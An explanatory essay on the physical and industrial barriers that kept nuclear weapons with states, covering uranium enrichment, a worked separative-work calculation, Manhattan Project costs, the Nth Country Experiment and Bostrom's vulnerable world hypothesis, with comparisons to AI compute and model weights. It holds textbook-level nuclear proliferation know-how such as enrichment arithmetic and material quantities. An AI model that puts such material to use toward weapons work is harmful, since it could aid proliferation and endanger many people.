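# Industrial and physical barriers that keep dangerous technologies restricted to states

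## What does it mean for a technology to be restricted to states?

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a dangerous technology that only governments have held. The United States built the first ones and dropped two on Japan in 1945. More than eighty years later, nine states have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimated in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that there were about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86% of them held by Russia and the United States. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but Kristensen and Knight-Boyle (2026) estimated in *Israeli nuclear weapons, 2026* that it has roughly 90.

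As far as anyone knows, no non-state actor (a person, group or company that is not a government) has ever had a nuclear weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this as the general belief in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies study for the US Congress, reports no known case of a terrorist group acquiring a nuclear weapon, or building a crude one, since an earlier commission's 2008 report.

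Some non-state groups have wanted nuclear weapons. Al-Qaeda tried to steal nuclear material and recruit scientists, and the *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment* (2025), from the nuclear security non-profit NTI, describes a recent resurgence of ideological groups that have voiced interest in weapons of mass destruction. At least one non-state group has also had radioactive material. In 1995 the Chechen leader Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, in a Moscow park. The authorities dug up a small explosive package containing caesium-137, which hospitals use to treat cancer. But such groups seem never to have had enough of the much scarcer material that a nuclear explosion needs, which may be why only states have nuclear weapons.

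No non-state group has nuclear weapons, and only nine of more than 190 states do. These two facts may have different explanations. Cost and difficulty could explain why a terrorist cell has no bomb, but they are a poor explanation of why Germany or Japan has none.

That matters for anyone trying to prevent proliferation, the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to new holders. Supply-side control means denying would-be holders the materials, equipment or knowledge they need, for example by refusing to sell a country certain machines. Demand-side policy means changing whether a state wants the weapon, for example by promising to defend it. Iran is a current example of both. The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) describes a growing debate in Tehran over whether to build a weapon (demand) and uncertainty over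 how much of the country's nuclear programme survived American and Israeli strikes (supply). The count of nine is as of December 2026 and could change.

### The scarce material

Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but the number of neutrons varies. Atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons are called isotopes. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about 0.7% uranium-235, which has 143. Of the two, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. Plutonium can too, but it occurs in nature only in traces, and people make it by irradiating uranium in reactors. Here, "fissile material" means uranium-235 or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion.

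Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235 above its natural 0.7%. According to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), nearly all commercial reactor fuel contains between 3% and 5%. Uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched and is used mainly in naval reactors, some research reactors and weapons. Enrichment is difficult because uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 are the same element, so ordinary chemical methods barely separate them. An enrichment plant has to exploit the roughly 1% difference in their mass.

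The same element can fuel a power station or a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, known as safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in civil use. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), inspectors routinely compare a plant's records with its reports, measure the material, check seals, review surveillance and take environmental samples. If a government diverts material, these checks raise the chance that others find out in time to respond, but they don't physically prevent the diversion.

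### Four kinds of obstacle

People often say that nuclear weapons are "hard to make", which runs together obstacles of quite different kinds.

A physical barrier is an obstacle set by nature rather than by governments, so governments can't repeal it. For example, uranium-235 and uranium-238 are hard to separate because they are nearly identical.

An industrial barrier is the facilities, money, energy and skilled labour needed to get past a physical barrier. The first American plants to enrich uranium on a large scale pumped uranium gas through a series of hundreds of porous membranes, because each one enriched the gas only slightly, and they used enormous amounts of electricity. NRC's *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the US nuclear regulator, notes that newer technology needing far less power has since replaced such plants everywhere. Uranium-235 is as rare as it was in 1945, but separating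 it now costs less. An industrial barrier can therefore weaken while the physical barrier stays the same.

Knowledge is another barrier. Some of it can be written down, and governments can try to keep it secret, but the record is not encouraging. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the American project. Bostrom, drawing on the historian David Holloway, writes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

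The other form is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. It spreads mostly through the people who have it, so after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States set up programmes to engage Soviet weapon scientists in other work. But the National Academies committee judged that a terrorist group's main obstacle to building a crude nuclear device is getting enough fissile material, not expertise. Expertise probably matters more for a government that wants reliable warheads on missiles.

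Legal and diplomatic obstacles, such as treaties, export licences and sanctions, are the ones people create on purpose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, member states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards.

These obstacles are connected, because laws work better when breaking them leaves visible evidence. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that helping another country build a nuclear programme is relatively easy to notice, because it means moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders. A ban on something that anyone could assemble unseen from household goods would be nearly impossible to enforce, as Bostrom's thought experiment about bombs made of glass, metal and a battery illustrates.

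### Only states, or only rich organisations?

Cost sorts would-be builders by size. It does not sort them into governments and everyone else.

Some companies can enrich uranium. In the United States, two companies, Urenco USA in New Mexico and Centrus Energy in Ohio, hold licences for centrifuge plants. In 2012 the regulator also licensed a laser enrichment plant planned by General Electric and Hitachi, though no laser plant operates in the country today. Firms like these have overcome the industrial barrier that stops a terrorist cell, but they don't have permission to make weapons, and the governments they operate under would notice and stop them if they tried.

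A technology is restricted to states when physical and industrial barriers limit it to a small number of large organisations and the law excludes those that are not governments. Both are needed, because the barriers spare regulators from having to monitor everyone, and the law stops companies rich enough to overcome the barriers from producing weapons.

The combination also depends on states securing what they hold. According to the National Academies committee, nuclear weapons, the material for them and the expertise to design them are almost entirely under state control, so a terrorist group would need a state to help it, lose control of them or collapse.

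In AI, by contrast, companies have led development. Klyman and Piliero cite a count for 2023 in which firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. If barriers restrict the most advanced AI to a few actors, those actors are mainly companies. This is not necessarily worse than restriction to states, because a government can inspect and fine a company, while nobody has that kind of authority over a nuclear-armed state. But it does mean that high cost alone is no evidence that a technology will end up with states.

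### Training, running, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Running the model means using the finished weights to respond to a request. Both take compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), large training runs and large services built on trained models often need thousands of these chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Running a single copy for a single user takes far less compute.

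*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how companies release their models, explains that weights capture what a model has learned. They are numbers stored in files, and anyone who has the files can copy them. A company can keep the weights private, give some users limited access, or let anyone download them, which makes the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall weights after their release. Even if the weights stay private, another developer can train a model on the stronger model's outputs without seeing its weights, a method called distillation.

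Nuclear technology has no real counterpart to a file of AI model weights. Drawings of a bomb are just as easy to copy, but no one can build a bomb from them without fissile material. A copied model works as soon as it is on suitable chips, which the recipient may already own or be able to rent.

### Four tests

Whether a technology is likely to stay with states, or with any small set of holders, depends largely on the answers to four questions.

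1. Is there an input that nothing can replace?
2. Is it costly to make and hard to hide?
3. Is the finished product expensive to copy?
4. Do the states able to supply the input want to restrict it?

The irreplaceable input comes first because controls have to apply to something specific. For nuclear weapons, the list of possible materials is very short. Besides the uranium-235 and plutonium already mentioned, the IAEA includes uranium-233, which reactors can make from thorium. All three require an enrichment plant or a reactor. If someone found a widely available substitute, controls on the original materials would immediately lose most of their value.

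High costs keep out small groups, while visibility lets governments deal with organisations that can afford those costs. An expensive technology may still be hard to see. If a costly plant fit inside an ordinary warehouse, its price would deter amateurs, but a determined state could build it undetected. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI compute does well on visibility because it is detectable at scale and easy to measure. The paper also says that restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder.

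Physical and digital objects differ most in how easily they can be copied. Each atomic bomb needs several kilograms of its own fissile material, so the hundredth bomb is limited by the same scarcity as the first. Kristensen and Korda rely on this when they estimate national arsenals partly from how much fissile material each state has probably produced. A digital object can be copied with almost no resources, so a scarce and visible input limits only who can make the first one. After that, keeping it restricted depends on whether the first holder can prevent leaks.

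What states want is a political question, and the answer can change without any change in the physics. Concentrated supply makes restriction possible because few suppliers have to agree, but it also means that any one of them can undermine it. Russia provides about 44% of the world's enrichment services, according to the US Department of Energy. A supplier can also loosen its own rules. The Arms Control Association objects that a US nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia, which could take effect in December 2026, drops conditions that the United States fought to establish, including more intrusive inspections.

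How much states want to restrict a technology also depends on what they would give up by doing so. Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use and that AI has none, since the same system might help a chemist develop a medicine or a terrorist make a poison. The nuclear line is less clear than they suggest, because the kind of machine that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it to weapons grade. But a supplier can sell a country reactor fuel and keep the enrichment plant at home. AI suppliers' willingness to restrict their technology will depend heavily on whether they can similarly sell the useful part while withholding the dangerous part.

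## Why did building a nuclear weapon take a national industry?

A nuclear weapon needs kilograms of fissile material, which in the 1940s was much harder to obtain than the knowledge of how to use it. To produce enough, the United States had to build some of the largest factories in the world.

### Why natural uranium does not explode

Each uranium nucleus that splits releases energy and two or three neutrons. If, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the chain reaction grows. It has to grow very fast to cause an explosion, because the heat soon pushes the material apart and stops the reaction.

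Natural uranium can't sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs, because nearly all of it is uranium-238. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes materials that neutrons of any energy can split, such as uranium-235, from those that only fast neutrons can split. Uranium-238 is in the second group. Neutrons lose energy as they collide with nuclei, and uranium-238 absorbs many of the slowed ones without splitting. Some reactors run on natural uranium, but only with a material around the fuel that slows the neutrons greatly, which makes the reaction far too slow for a bomb.

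The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worked out the difference between the two isotopes in February 1939, within weeks of hearing that uranium could split. Inference's *A Letter* describes how. Over breakfast in Princeton, the physicist George Placzek told Bohr that his account of fission must be nonsense. Uranium absorbed neutrons especially well at one energy, so on Bohr's account it should also have split especially often at that energy, and it didn't. Soon after reaching his office, Bohr realized that uranium-238 was absorbing the neutrons at that energy and uranium-235 was splitting. His collaborator John Wheeler bet Placzek that this was right, and Placzek eventually paid.

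Neutrons pair up inside a nucleus. Uranium-235 has an odd number of them, so an incoming neutron completes a pair and releases enough extra energy to break the nucleus apart. Uranium-238 has an even number, so an incoming neutron is left unpaired and releases less energy.

Bohr found this reassuring. If a bomb could use only the rare isotope, someone would have to separate large amounts of it, and he thought that would take the resources of an entire country. He concluded that nobody could make a bomb in practice.

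### Separating two nearly identical atoms

The two isotopes of uranium are hard to separate chemically because their atoms have the same electrons and so react in almost the same way. The World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, mentions one French process that exploited a very slight chemical difference between them but never got past a pilot plant. Every method used on a large scale relies on their 1.27% difference in mass.

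In practice the difference is even smaller, because enrichment plants work with uranium as a gas, which requires combining it with fluorine. Each molecule contains six fluorine atoms, which add the same mass to either isotope. The heavier molecule has a mass of 352 units and the lighter one 349, a difference of less than 1%.

Gaseous diffusion, the method used at the largest American wartime plant, pumps uranium hexafluoride gas through porous barriers. Lighter molecules move slightly faster, so slightly more of them get through. Because a molecule's speed depends on the square root of its mass, the percentage difference in speed is only about half the percentage difference in mass. At best, one pass through a barrier multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by √(352/349), or about 1.0043.

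Uranium for weapons is typically about 90% uranium-235, a ratio of nine to one. In natural uranium the ratio is one to 140. Raising it about 1,260-fold in steps of 0.43% takes nearly 1,700 steps even with perfect barriers. Real barriers perform worse, and the Historical Marker Database's *K-25* reproduces a sign at the site of the wartime plant that gives the number of repetitions as about 3,000.

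### How much material a bomb needs

A small amount of uranium-235 can't sustain a chain reaction, even if it is pure. A small lump of metal has a lot of surface for its volume, so too many neutrons escape before they split anything. The smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, called the critical mass, is measured in kilograms, so a laboratory technique that produces specks of uranium-235 doesn't bring anyone much closer to a weapon.

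In its inspections, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is roughly the amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is neither a critical mass nor the minimum a bomb needs, though people often mistake it for the minimum.

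The US Department of Energy's figure for plutonium is 4 kg, half the IAEA's. Moore points out that if the IAEA also used 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. The IAEA's figure therefore depends partly on budgets and is not a physical constant.

### A worked example

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much separating effort a task takes. The formula compares what comes out of a plant with what went in:

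SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

P, W and F are the masses in kilograms of the enriched product, the waste and the natural uranium fed in. Each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. V is a "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. This makes sense as a measure of effort because a plant turns one mixed material into two less mixed ones.

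Take 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, from a plant whose waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. (The IAEA counts only the uranium-235, so this is slightly less than one significant quantity. A full one would be about 27.8 kg at this enrichment.) The uranium-235 that goes in has to equal the uranium-235 that comes out, which fixes the amount of natural uranium:

F = P · (xp − xw) / (xf − xw) = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 5,456 kg

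The rest is arithmetic.

| Material | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 25 | 90% | 1.758 | 44 |
| Waste | 5,431 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 31,345 |
| Natural uranium | 5,456 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 26,566 |

Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third gives about 4,800 SWU. The plant takes in about 5.5 tonnes of uranium and discards all but 25 kg.

By the time the uranium reaches 4%, an ordinary level for reactor fuel, the plant has done about two-thirds of the 4,800 SWU. The rest of the enrichment takes less work because, according to the World Nuclear Association, there is much less material left to process. In this example, the original five and a half tonnes has shrunk to about 600 kg at 4%. A country that enriches uranium for reactors has therefore already learned to do most of the work of enriching it for weapons.

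Gaseous diffusion uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association, so the example needs about 12 million kilowatt-hours. The physicist Cameron Reed says in *Kilowatts to Kilotons* that his household uses about 600 kilowatt-hours a month. At that rate, the electricity for this one batch would last him nearly 1,700 years.

Averaged over a year, that is about 1.4 megawatts, which is not much for an industrial country. La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity*, a page from a French physics institute, argues that diffusion required too much power for middle-sized nations. This is true of big commercial plants. The one at Tricastin in France needed the output of three or four nuclear reactors to run at full capacity, though it could supply fuel for 90. For a country that wanted only a few bombs, the electricity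 bill was probably a smaller problem than building the plant at all. Even a few bombs required the full number of stages, because a plant with half of them would produce uranium too weakly enriched for any bomb.

The example also understates the electricity the wartime plants needed, because 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU is a figure for mature technology. Y-12, an Oak Ridge plant that separated the isotopes with electromagnets, used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours by the end of July 1945, according to Reed. That is more than 130 times the electricity use in the example, and by then the United States had enough enriched uranium for only one bomb.

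### Making plutonium instead

Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemistry can separate the two, but the plutonium must first be made in a reactor. There, uranium-238, the isotope that hinders the chain reaction in a uranium bomb, absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays.

A country can skip enrichment by making plutonium, but it then needs a reactor and a chemical plant. Only a little of the uranium in the reactor fuel turns into plutonium. The fuel also fills up with fragments of split nuclei, which are so radioactive that workers have to handle the fuel by remote control from behind heavy shielding. Chemistry that would be routine with another material therefore requires a large, specialised industrial operation.

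The IAEA's estimates of how quickly a state could turn various materials into metal bomb components show how much of the difficulty lies in these steps. The agency estimates seven to ten days for pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three months for plutonium still inside used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other parts of the weapon.

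### What the Manhattan Project built

The United States didn't know which route would work, so it tried both. The Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb, had spent about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives this breakdown:

| Where the money went | Million dollars, at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
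| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) converts the total to about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Consumer prices have risen by more than 40% since then, so today's equivalent is over $40 billion. The article also reports that about 80% of the money went to plants that produced fissile material, while Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, got 4%.

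The project was expensive, but it cost the United States less than 1% of what the country spent on the war and, by Brookings' figures, less than a third of what it spent on tanks. Brookings also divides the cost by the four bombs produced by August 1945 and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. That average is a bit misleading because, as Wellerstein notes, nearly three-quarters of the spending was on plant rather than operations, and the factories could go on making material for more bombs.

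The workforce was enormous too. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) found from the project's records that employment peaked at 125,310. Turnover was high, with a fifth of Hanford's construction workers leaving in an average month. Allowing for turnover, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the project during the war, or one in every 250 Americans. Los Alamos and its related sites employed a couple of thousand at most.

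The Army bought about 60,000 acres of farmland at Oak Ridge in 1942, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. Planners expected to house 30,000 people there. The Atomic Heritage Foundation reports that the population had reached 75,000 by 1945, which made Oak Ridge the fifth-largest city in Tennessee.

The largest building was K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant. The Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building* describes a U-shaped structure half a mile long and 1,000 feet wide that was bigger than the Pentagon, cost $500 million and employed 12,000 workers. Construction began before engineers had finished designing the process the building would house.

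In August 1945, its peak month, the Oak Ridge site alone used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, an average of 269 megawatts, or 0.9% of US generation. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, wrote in his memoirs that the site used one-seventh of all the power generated in the United States, and the Department of Energy repeated the claim. Reed checked it against the records and found that it was about 16 times too high. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the regional supplier's capacity, which was about one-eighth.

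Hanford was more spread out, covering roughly 600 square miles according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. Workers there built three reactors, three huge chemical plants and a complex that made more than a million pieces of uranium fuel. The government used its war powers to take the land from about 1,500 residents, some of whom had only 30 days to leave, and barred Native American tribes who had used it since long before the United States existed. A private company could have hired the workers, but it could not have forced people off the land.

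No one could completely hide a project this size. Hanford drew so much power from the Columbia River dams that the regional electricity agency received a request to supply an unexplained "mystery load". In April 1944, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, Oregon congressman Homer Angell publicly linked that load to a new weapon. Wartime censors tried and failed to stop a Portland newspaper from printing his remarks. The project stayed secret anyway, apparently because nobody outside it connected these clues.

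Some of this expense was insurance against technical failure. Oak Ridge had three kinds of enrichment plant because nobody could be sure that any one of them would work, and the heavy water plants were a backup for the Hanford reactors. Builders started on K-25's power station first partly because the government could sell it to the local utility if gaseous diffusion failed, according to a history held by OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office.

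A later country that knew what worked could avoid much of this expense, so the Manhattan Project's budget overstates the minimum cost of a bomb, perhaps by a lot. But Wellerstein cites estimates that the next project, the Soviet one, still used about 600,000 people even with the help of spies, a share of the population similar to the Manhattan Project's.

Bohr visited Los Alamos during the war and learned what the Americans had built. He reportedly reminded the physicist Edward Teller of his prediction that "it couldn't be done without turning the whole country into a factory", and added that the Americans had done just that. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists had been necessary, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

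Germany is the best example, because its programme never got from the laboratory to industrial production. Wellerstein thinks this matters much more than the still-debated question of how well Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, understood the bomb. German scientists were wrong about several things, but they would have had no fissile material even if they had been right about all of them.

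### Why secrecy was the weaker barrier

In *Open-Source Nukes*, the law scholar Karl Muth contrasts two ways of keeping nuclear weapons from spreading: secrecy, which hides how to build a weapon, and scarcity, which limits the ingredients. He quotes the Franck Report, which a group of Manhattan Project scientists sent to the US government in June 1945, before the first bomb had exploded. The scientists warned that the bomb could not remain America's secret for more than a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the science behind it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

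The American government seems to have understood which parts of the project were worth hiding. Its official account, the Smyth Report of 1945, was full of physics but left out the chemistry, the metallurgy and the details of the big plants. According to Wellerstein, the report focused on physics because that was the least secret part. Physicists around the world had known about chain reactions and the basic ideas behind enrichment well before Hiroshima. Secrecy probably slowed other countries down, mainly by making the industrial work harder to imitate.

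The largest secret was that a bomb was possible, and the United States gave that away by using one.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the US government's nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to see how far someone could get toward a nuclear weapon without secret information. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had the bomb, and American officials worried about which countries would be next, a concern they called the "Nth country problem". The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified government documents, has assembled what is publicly known about the experiment.

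Livermore assigned two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon. It had to be powerful enough that a small country with a few such weapons would have more influence in its foreign relations. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of the three was a weapon designer.

The physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified technical help, including time on the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. The laboratory allowed them to communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that they couldn't learn from someone's facial expression that they were on the right track.

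The organisers had expected the design to take a year. The physicists, who worked on it part-time, took about three and finished a complete design on paper in the spring of 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapon designer who edited the final report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

How much this proves depends first on whether the design would have worked. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, was sceptical and pointed out that government censors had blacked out nearly everything that would settle the matter. In the fragments that remained, the laboratory's reviewers disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers and wrote that their confidence in the size of the explosion seemed unwarranted. The only public evidence that anyone but the designers thought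 the design would work was Dobson's recollection of a conversation decades earlier.

The documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 make success look more likely. A State Department notice from the time describes the result as a workable design, and in another document Frank tells an audience of officials that the experiment was a success and that this fact was not classified. But nobody built the device, so it is not certain that it would have worked. The technical assessment is still secret, and "success" could mean anything from a full-sized explosion to a much smaller one.

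Even if the design was good, it may have taken unusually able physicists to produce it. The laboratory had chosen the three carefully, and they were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When officials asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. The three also saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, without testing one.

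The physicists only designed a bomb. They never had to make a part, handle plutonium or get a team of engineers to do something for the first time. Frank thought that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that real understanding was much harder to pass on. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much tacit knowledge a real programme would need, since the participants never reached the stage where they would have needed most of it.

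It does suggest that by the 1960s, secrecy about the basic design was unreliable protection. Three capable newcomers had got at least close to a working weapon using published sources. Many governments had more than a few good physicists, so they could presumably do the same.

The experiment's final report also estimated the fictional country's costs, the largest of which by far was producing the plutonium. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build, plus about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. Real projects tend to cost more than paper estimates, but even without adjusting for inflation, $60 million was less than a sixth of what the United States had spent on Hanford two decades earlier. Getting the material was still the main obstacle in 1967, but it no longer seemed to require half a million people.

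## What if nuclear weapons had been easy to build?

The first atomic bombs required a national industry because of a few physical properties of uranium. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a very simple method had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

### Szilard's dilemma

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction on the way. In Bostrom's fictional version, Szilard also realises that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way.

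Szilard would want to keep the method secret, but other physicists would be likely to have the same idea, so he would have to persuade them not to publish anything that leads to it. They would have little reason to agree unless he told them why, and telling them would mean more people knew how to make the bomb. The real Szilard did ask colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions, but he had much less to hide, because knowing about chain reactions doesn't give anyone fissile material.

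In both versions, Szilard gets Albert Einstein's help and they write to President Roosevelt. The real US government eventually responded by building the bomb, but in Bostrom's story it tries to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, without being able to say why. Universities close their physics departments, and the students and lecturers they expel wonder what the danger is. Some work it out and tell others to show that they know. Someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret on purpose, government employees reveal information by accident, and scientists abroad make the discovery independently.

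With so many people involved, a leak is close to certain even if nearly all of them are discreet. If 300 people know the secret and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Governments could try to ban the ingredients instead, but civilisation can't do without metal. A ban on glass is conceivable once bombs have destroyed a few cities, but pieces of glass would remain for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries from the police. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people flee the cities and governments enforce the bans with informants, constant surveillance and execution on the spot. In his pessimistic version, society breaks up into warring factions, and the explosions stop only when nobody can build a bomb any more. Even then, survivors would remember the method or physicists would rediscover it.

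Bostrom concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." His scenario can't be used to estimate how likely the discovery of an easily made weapon is, since he made up the physics. But he argues convincingly that secrecy, research bans and controls on materials would all fail if a weapon had no scarce ingredient.

### How easy is too easy?

Bostrom uses the story to introduce the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that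 it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition is more or less how the world works now. It has three features:

- States can't monitor people well enough to reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate on global problems, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
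- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Easily built nuclear weapons would be what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that devastation is extremely likely when preventive policing and global governance are limited. The
danger comes from what he calls the "apocalyptic residual", the actors who would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly themselves.

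Whether a weapon is too easy to build depends on how much damage each use does. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons in a year. Bostrom thinks this might not count as too easy, because most cities would probably survive, although a group like al-Qaeda would become much more dangerous. But if the same team could spend the year making a disease that kills billions, a single success anywhere would be a global catastrophe.

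*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is surely true, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of over eight billion.

Bostrom also argues that halving the size of this group would reduce the risk by perhaps only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future technology would require one such person or many thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as about equally likely. Halving the group covers only about a third of one tenfold range, so it makes a difference in few of the possible cases.

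*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a similar problem with two numbers: how many actors have a civilisation-ending technology (E), and how likely each is to use it in a given year (P). If the actors decide independently and neither number changes, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P) to the power of E × y. If each actor has a one-in-10,000 chance of using the technology in a given year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 770 years with nine actors, but only about nine months with 9,000. These inputs are invented, and real states deter one another rather than acting independently, but the example illustrates why limiting the number of actors with a technology can matter as much as making each of them more responsible.

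### If ordinary uranium had been enough

A nuclear bomb made from glass and batteries would require physics very different from our own. Imagining smaller changes to the facts better shows which of them made nuclear weapons hard to build.

The most dangerous change would be to make uranium-238 usable in a bomb. The real isotope isn't absurdly far from this, because fast neutrons do split some of it. If it had split somewhat more readily, nobody would have needed an enrichment plant or a reactor to get bomb material. In the previous section's example, it took 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium to produce 25 kg of weapons material. If a bomb still needed the same amount, any 25 kg of refined uranium would do. Mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes of uranium a year, and every 10,000 tonnes would be enough for 400,000 bombs.

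Civilisation would probably have had a better chance than in Bostrom's story, because uranium is much harder to get than glass. Governments could have seized the mines and banned nuclear power, so that nobody had a legal reason to own uranium. But there are large deposits on several continents, and any government that controlled one could have built the bomb. Terrorists would only have needed to steal or smuggle some uranium, or take it when a state collapsed.

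Missiles and long-range bombers would still have been hard to make, so controls on them would have mattered more than they do now. But those controls wouldn't have stopped anyone from hiding a bomb in a shipping container. At present, a government that did this would be one of very few suspects. If fifty states and an unknown number of armed groups had nuclear weapons, it could more easily hope to escape blame.

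A bomb might also have needed much less material. Suppose it took 25 grams of enriched uranium instead of 25 kg. Separative work is proportional to the amount of product, so enrichment would take about 5 SWU instead of 4,800. Even with gaseous diffusion, that is about 12,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as Reed's household uses in 20 months. Uranium-235 would be just as rare and as hard to separate, but a good laboratory might have managed to produce enough for a bomb. Safeguards would also have been nearly hopeless. According to Moore, the IAEA aims to inspect often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. It couldn't do that if a significant quantity were only a few grams.

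### If uranium-235 had been more common

Uranium-235 used to make up a larger share of natural uranium, because it decays faster than uranium-238. Its half-life is 710 million years, compared with about 4.5 billion for uranium-238. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (Davis, Gould and Sharapov, 2014) gives its share as 17% when the solar system formed and 2.3% about 1.4 billion years ago, compared with 0.72% now.

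In June 1972, staff at a French enrichment plant found slightly too little uranium-235 in a sample. Investigators traced the uranium to the Oklo mines in Gabon, where, according to *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017), uranium-235 made up as little as 0.29% of the uranium in some of the ore. The missing uranium-235 had split in natural nuclear reactors about two billion years earlier, when it made up about 3.7% of natural uranium.

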